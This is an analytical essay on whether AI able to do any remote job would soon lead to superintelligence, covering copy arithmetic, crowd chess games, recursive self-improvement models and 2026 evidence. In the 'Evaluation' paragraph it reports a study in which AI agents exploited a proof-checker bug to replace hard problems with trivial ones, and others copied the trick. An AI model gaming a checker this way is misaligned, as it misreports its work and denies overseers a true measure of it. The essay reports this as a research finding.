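The practical version of the objection is harder to answer, because even an AI no smarter than a typical worker would have abilities that no worker has. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers become more powerful. The last column shows what each might mean for an AI accountant.

| Advantage | How it works | An AI accountant could |
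|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's models can already take in several books in seconds | Read ten years of a client's invoices before a meeting |
| Thinking speed | More computing power allows faster reasoning, or more reasoning in parallel | Close the month's books in an hour |
| Memory | A computer can hold and store far more than a brain | Know the tax law of every country |
| Independence from hardware | The AI can move to another computer, possibly while it is running | Keep working when a server fails |
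| Exact copying | A copy has the same memories as well as the same program | Become 50 trained accountants in tax season |
| Shared experience | Copies can pass what they learn to each other quickly | Learn a new rule once for all 50 |

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre adds that an AI doesn't tire, and that developers can transfer whole sets of skills by merging the knowledge in separate neural networks.

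Some of these advantages have limits. Genewein and colleagues note that an agent can't always learn to make decisions just by watching records of another agent's decisions. They also mention the researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has helped people, because exchanging so little information forced them to form rich mental models of the world and of each other. A machine that can send everything it knows may not need such models and so may not develop them.

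All-rounder would still be superhuman in some respects from its first day, because it could read a book in a second and work in 50 places at once, which no person can do. But most of the advantages in the table are about how fast and how much it can think. They would make All-rounder superintelligent only if enough ordinary thinking could achieve the same results as much better thinking.

### What 10,000 copies amount to

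Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person. In a year of ordinary office hours, they do as much work as 100,000 people. If they run for all 8,760 hours of the year, instead of the 2,000 a full-time employee works, they do as much as about 438,000 people.

Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI requires an AI to do better in one year than, say, 20,000 experts do in ten years, or 200,000 worker-years of work. The 10,000 copies supply more than twice that much work, so they meet the standard for quantity, but they are only as good as the workers they imitate.

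Genewein and colleagues see merit in both sides of this argument. They point out that running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. But they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence. Their definition allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies.

The remote-worker definition mostly concerns whether an AI can fill one position. A single copy of an AI that meets it could be an ordinary worker, yet be part of something much more capable if a company runs a million copies.

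Extra copies help only with the part of a project that they can divide. The time a project takes is roughly:

T = s × W/k + (1 − s) × W/(n × k)

- W is the time one person would need.
- s is the share of the work that has to happen one step after another.
- k is the speed of each copy relative to a person.
- n is the number of copies.

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 years, and 5% of the work consists of steps that each depend on the last. With 10,000 copies of an AI working at ten times human speed, the 950 years of work that can be divided among them take about three and a half days, but the other 50 years of work still take five years. The project finishes about 200 times as fast as it would with one person, even though the copies can do 100,000 times as much work. Using a million copies would hardly speed it up further. Using faster copies would, except where the next step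 is an experiment that can't be sped up, such as waiting for mice to grow old.

Some of the work also goes into coordination, though perhaps less than in a human company. Large companies need layers of managers because the chief executive can't talk to everyone. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee.

### Ideas that no copy can reach

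Some problems depend on a single idea. If each copy has a chance p of finding the idea, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies finds it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy of an AI independently has a one in 10,000 chance of coming up with an idea, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 copies will do so, and with 100,000 copies it is almost certain. Running more copies can therefore make up for a good deal of mediocrity. But if the idea is beyond what this kind of AI can think of, the chance is zero for any number of copies.

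Identical copies may also make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case 10,000 attempts are little more useful than one. Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups to members working in parallel and to the differences between them that come from specialisation. It is an open question whether near-identical copies with different instructions can gain much from such differences. Their owner could train some of them on different material, but they would then be closer to a varied team than to copies.

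More time to think can improve an AI's results. A chess program, for example, usually plays better if it has longer to search through possible moves. But Genewein and colleagues argue against the view that intelligence is largely search, which would make a faster computer a smarter one. They say brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. Programs improved mainly by learning which possibilities to ignore. Giving All-rounder ten times as long would probably improve its work, but nobody knows by how much, and each further increase may help less.

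Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed that today's models may be good at combining existing concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones, because they learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

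No single person of that time could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries and many observations, so the fair comparison is with a long succession of models that run experiments and learn from each other's results. Lerchner's proposal is still a hypothesis. If it is right, an AI could fall short of the best scientists in history and still do nearly every remote job, since few jobs involve inventing a concept as basic as force.

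### Kasparov against 50,000 people

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a single game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day for each move, discussed it on a public forum, and played whichever option got the most votes. Four players aged 14 to 19 advised them.

The crowd played far better than its average member could have. On the tenth move it chose a new idea from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, which made the position much more complicated. Krush then organised the forum's analysis into one large tree of variations, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, the advantage changed hands several times. Kasparov said he had spent more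 time analysing this game than any other.

Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Later computer analysis showed that the crowd could have drawn from the position after move 50, and that its losing mistake was move 54, which Krush had recommended. The other three advisers had all suggested moves that would have kept the draw. A large group can therefore fail even when several of its members find a good enough answer, because the group also has to recognise its best idea.

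Later games had mixed results. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, reports that Magnus Carlsen drew with a Norwegian crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat another in 2014, and that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. In 2025, Carlsen drew with more than 143,000 people in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025).

TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the 2025 crowd came within 700 votes of playing a fifth move that would have lost a piece, and that 35% of voters chose it. The crowd had five coaches, one of whom said its discussions became more organised as the game went on. Better organisation may have contributed as much to the draw as the extra players did.

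The crowd won none of these five games, though they aren't a complete list of such contests. The games suggest that a well-organised crowd can play at about a champion's level, but not that it plays far above that level, as a superintelligence would have to.

The 1999 chess crowd had both advantages and disadvantages compared with copies of an AI. It included a few very strong players, such as Krush, who found many of its best moves, whereas 50,000 copies of a median player would have had no stronger player to follow. But AI copies could share their analysis instantly and wouldn't have to vote publicly on every move. In the 1999 game, Krush's recommendation for move 58 reached the organisers late because of a mix-up over an email.

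Both sides in Kasparov's 1999 game against the crowd had help from chess programs. Kasparov also consulted other players, and he later admitted to reading the crowd's forum during the game. Chess has a clear winner, while in much office work people disagree about which answer was best even after the work is finished.

### Expert-level AI

Expert-level AI scores 200 in every profession, which puts it between All-rounder and Polymath. Aguirre calls a system "full" AGI if it performs at or above expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. He compares its intelligence to that of a large collection of top experts combined, but reserves "superintelligence" for systems beyond full AGI.

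The argument for calling expert-level AI a form of superintelligence is that it would be an expert in every field, while few people are experts in even two. As a rough calculation, suppose that one person in 10,000 is a top expert in any given field, and that expertise in one field doesn't affect the odds of expertise in another. In a world of eight billion people, about 80 would be top experts in both protein chemistry and chip design, and probably none of them would also be a top expert in patent law. An expert-level AI would have all three kinds of expertise and every other combination, so it could notice connections that no living person has the knowledge to see.

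A company can hire three experts, but they have to explain their fields to each other and may not know which facts the others would find useful. The AI's advantage should therefore be largest for problems that cross several fields. For a problem that needs only one field, such as number theory, expertise in other fields adds little, and the AI would only match the best mathematician.

People could also check the work of an expert-level AI better than that of a superintelligence. Any part of the work that falls within one field could be judged by a human specialist who is as good as the AI, as a colleague would judge it, but no human would be as good as a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues count the lack of reliable ways to evaluate superhuman work among the main problems that could hold back progress beyond AGI.

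With enough copies, expert-level AI comes much closer to the paper's definition of ASI. The 438,000 worker-years from 10,000 fast copies would be years of expert work. On an easily divided problem such as designing an airliner, the copies might well do better in a year than 20,000 people would in ten, not counting the time needed to build and test prototypes. But they would have no such advantage on a problem that needs an idea beyond the best human minds. The definition requires success at virtually all tasks, so expert-level AI would meet it only if few important problems needed such ideas.

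### What remains under each version of the definition

The gap between the remote-worker definition and superintelligence depends on the comparison group. This table applies the earlier model to three versions of the definition, again with 1,000 occupations, the same bell curve and the same spread. Each figure is the number of standard deviations the AI is above the median worker when it first meets that version.

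| The AI must match | In its worst occupation | In a typical occupation | In its best occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median worker | 0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| The 90th percentile | 1.3 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| The best worker | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.9 |

The best human worker is at 4.4. The AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence is a lead over that person of twice 4.4, or 8.8, so the threshold is about 13.2.

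If AGI only has to match the median worker in each remote job, it is still mostly distinct from superintelligence. Such an AI is worse than the best worker in a typical occupation and only average in the occupation it does worst. Expecting it to outthink every scientist assumes much more than the definition includes.

Under the 90th-percentile version of the definition, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses, the AI is about as good as the best worker in a typical occupation. It would be close to expert-level AI on average but noticeably weaker in some fields. A company that ran many copies of it could probably outperform any human organisation at work that is easy to divide among them, so the AI would differ from superintelligence mainly on the hardest ideas and in its weakest fields.

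Under the top-expert version, AGI and superintelligence differ only in how far the AI surpasses people. The AI matches the best person in the occupation where it is weakest and surpasses the best person in nearly all others. If superintelligence means outperforming every individual human by any margin, as at the top of Google DeepMind's scale, this AI is superintelligent or almost so. It doesn't meet the AI Futures Project's standard, because it reaches only 10.9 in its best occupation and the threshold is 13.2. An AI whose ability varied twice as much across occupations would pass that threshold in its best occupations, at about 17, but would reach only about 11 in a typical one.

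## Would AI that can do any remote job soon lead to superintelligence?

AI research is largely a remote job. Researchers read papers, write code, run experiments on computers in distant data centres and discuss the results, and they can do nearly all of this from home. An AI that can do any remote job could therefore work on its successor. If the successor were better at AI research, it could build an even better one, and so on, in a process called recursive self-improvement.

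Whether AI that can do any remote job would quickly lead to superintelligence depends on how much each generation of AI can improve the next. This might get easier with each generation, or harder as the easy improvements run out. Estimates from 2026 suggest that AI doesn't yet help AI research enough to keep progress accelerating by itself, but its contribution is growing.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

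The best-known recent argument for a fast transition comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*. He measures progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power a developer has multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that power. His argument has five steps:

1. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Roughly half of this, in orders of magnitude, comes from more hardware and half from better algorithms, so each contributes a factor of about 3.2.
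2. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another increase of about 100,000 times by the end of 2027, plus better tools, would plausibly produce AI that can do an AI researcher's job.
3. A company could then run hundreds of millions of copies of this AI, and before long they might work at about 100 times human speed.
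4. The copies would make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. Ten years at a factor of 3.2 a year comes to another 100,000 times.
5. That is as big a jump as the one from GPT-4 to AGI, so it would take AI from human level to far beyond it. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

The fourth step is less extreme than it looks. If a company with 1,000 human researchers added 100 million equally good AI researchers, it would have about 100,000 times as much labour, even if the AIs worked at human speed. Aschenbrenner expects only ten times as much progress, which allows for a lot of wasted and duplicated work. But the new researchers would have to share roughly the same computers for their experiments. If progress depends mostly on experiments, even a tenfold speed-up could be too much to expect.

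The last step is weaker because it relies on an analogy with children growing up. An AI with 100,000 times the effective compute of an AGI would surely be more capable, but the difference between a preschooler and a high-school student can't be used to measure abilities beyond those of any adult.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

Recursive improvement is one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could follow all four at once, and progress on one would often help the others.

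One route to superintelligence is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If this lasted ten years, a company that can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion copies. It is much less clear how much more capable each increase would make AI.

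Developers might instead discover a new way to build AI, such as a different kind of network or hardware that works more like a brain. This could bring a sudden improvement that nobody can forecast from past trends. Superintelligence could also emerge from many AGIs that divide up work as people do in companies and markets, even if no single AI were smarter than a person.

Recursive improvement can also take several forms. Most obviously, AI could write better code and design better chips for its successors, but it could produce training data for them too, such as proofs and solved problems. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself, although its basic design stayed the same. Groups of AIs could also specialise, do the same work with less computing power, and use the savings to add more members. To illustrate the value of specialisation,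 Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with all the right books.

They list seven obstacles that could slow these routes down, along with things that might offset each one:

| Obstacle | Why progress might slow | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human-made material | AI-generated data, simulations and practice |
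| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Limits of current methods | Large neural networks may not be enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Far more AI researchers |
| New concepts | AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form its own | Learning from experiments, or large groups of AIs |
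| Evaluation | Nobody has a reliable way to score superhuman work | AI that helps to build and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether any of these obstacles would stop progress or only slow it. They suspect that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor one. Improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and people take years to train. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. The extra researchers would speed up only the thinking, since they would still need experiments.

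Evaluation looks harder to solve. In one study, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If AI systems doing research used a checker like this to judge their successors, each generation could get better at fooling the checker without getting any better at research.

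### When one improvement leads to a bigger one

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this isn't guaranteed, because even fully automated research can run into diminishing returns.

Suppose AI improves its own algorithms in rounds of equal length, and the first round makes them 20% more efficient. The table shows what happens if the percentage gain then grows, stays the same or shrinks with each round.

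| Each gain compared with the last | First three gains | Efficiency after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth larger | 20%, 24%, 28.8% | 57 times the original |
| The same | 20%, 20%, 20% | 6.2 times |
| One-fifth smaller | 20%, 16%, 12.8% | 2.3 times |

If each gain is a fifth smaller than the last, efficiency never exceeds about 2.6 times the original, no matter how many rounds there are. AI improves itself in all three cases, but the improvement speeds up only in the first.

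Cunningham and colleagues call the first case "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up even if the company adds no people or computers. In their model it happens when:

a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research, or how many percent more efficient algorithms eventually become if research effort rises by 1%.
- b is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
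- c is how many points AI gains on the index as its algorithms improve.

They set a at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. From past models they estimate c at about 6.5, so a 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 points. For the product to exceed 1, b has to be more than about 0.15 (1/6.5), which means each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

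Nobody has measured b directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

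At that rate, a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to enough extra research for a further gain of about 5.6%, then one of about 3%, and so on. The gains would total about 23%, so the feedback would more than double the original improvement, but each gain would be smaller than the last.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required AI to make researchers more than nine times as productive. But b probably isn't constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later.

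### Computers, experiments and factories

AI can make some parts of research thousands of times faster while leaving others almost unchanged. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so it becomes not quite twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

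Experiments might not speed up even if the rest of AI research does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A million AI systems doing research might come up with ideas very quickly, but they would have to wait for computers to test them. They could choose their experiments better than people do and learn more from each one. How far good judgement can replace computing power is one of the main things researchers disagree about, and attempts to estimate it from past data have been inconclusive.

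Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either that compute or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

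Building computers takes factories, power stations and building permits, and an AI can't speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete just by thinking. Genewein and colleagues expect manufacturing to dampen self-improvement for this reason. Local opposition can also slow construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

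Money can also speed up AI progress. If better AI earns a company more, the company can buy more chips and use them to make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could accelerate progress even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to do so on its own. The economic loop would be slower, because the company has to sell its products and then wait for the chips.

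### The evidence from 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff went from writing code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and more recently to working with agents that write and edit whole files. Each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, since an AI can easily write 800 lines where a good programmer would write 100.

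In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, which said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Despite the increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are more consistent than they seem. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time, and Claude now does it instantly, people can finish the rest in 74% of the original time, which makes research only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger, but AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace this way.

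Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged it could be making progress twice as fast as in 2024–2025. If so, Woodhouse argues, the company would largely meet its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the term's meaning is contested. In a 2026 METR research note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or for progress made without people.

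OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement, describes 2026 as the year coding agents really took off at OpenAI. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The agents still need far too much help to design the next model alone.

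The futurist Ramez Naam uses data like these in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* to estimate that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability speeds up research less than the one before, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also sees no sign of acceleration yet, although he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

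Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two, a much smaller gap than Naam's. Part of the difference may come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using 1.4 instead of 4 in the same calculation gives about 2% per point, which would make the loop too weak by a factor of about seven. That is within Naam's range, though he may have used a different method.

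Some newer evidence weakens Naam's claim that there is no acceleration to see. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the blog that published Naam's essay, quotes a METR report on an acceleration in Anthropic's progress that began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the report, because it relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

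The same post describes an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields, he says, a persistent AI can find many results that people have overlooked. But a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, whereas finding out whether a new training method works for the largest models may take months and cost a lot of money. AI is therefore likely to first speed up the parts of AI research where tests are quick and cheap.

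Overall, the evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research noticeably but can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself. Todd reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* This shouldn't reassure us about 2028, though. In its note, METR lists many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid one.

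### How long the transition might take

Aschenbrenner puts AGI in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, about three years later. He assumes that automated researchers would make ten years of algorithmic progress in one, and that this would be enough to go far beyond human ability. Naam describes a faster version of the theory, in which the transition takes a year, months or even days. A transition of days would leave no time to build hardware or run long experiments, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from better software on existing computers.

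Many experts have expected a longer wait. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers how long it would take to get from AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person to AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. The survey is old, but few others have asked about the interval itself and not just the date of each milestone.

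Scaling alone could also shorten the interval, at least for superintelligence through sheer numbers. Suppose that the first company with AGI can run 10,000 copies, each doing as much as one full-time worker. The test in the previous sections, to beat 20,000 experts who work for ten years, takes about 200,000 worker-years of work in a single year, or 20 times as much. How soon the company could run enough copies depends on what keeps growing:

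| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time to run 20 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 times | About 16 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | About 2 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | About 7 years |

These times are based only on the amount of work. If the hardest problems need ideas that no copy of the AI can come up with, the company would still be waiting for better AI even after it had all the copies it could use.

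Several people have also forecast when the loop might start to run without human researchers. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. None of these is a forecast of superintelligence, because an AI could build a successor only slightly better than itself.

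A slow transition could also lead to superintelligence. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

### The milestones may come in a different order

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI that can do AI research, not every remote job. Companies will probably automate AI research before many other jobs, because it consists largely of programming and mathematics, which current AI is best at, and a program can score much of the work. AI companies also know the job well, since their staff do it.

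The acceleration could therefore begin before any AI meets the remote-worker definition. Suppose that AI takes over AI research in 2028, meets the definition in 2031 and becomes superintelligent in 2032. Superintelligence would then arrive one year after AGI but four years after AI took over AI research. Someone who waited for AGI before preparing for superintelligence would have only the last of those four years to prepare.

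The acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, AI progress is more likely to speed up on tasks such as software, games and mathematics than on all tasks. An AI company can generate endless programming exercises, but its AI may need to spend months working in hospitals to learn how they handle complaints. AI could therefore make major discoveries in mathematics for years while people still do many ordinary remote jobs.

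Narrow progress might become broad quite suddenly. If an AI that does AI research invented a way for AI to learn a new skill from a few examples and remember it, copies of the AI could start learning the remaining jobs at once. Automated AI research would then have come before AGI and led to it.
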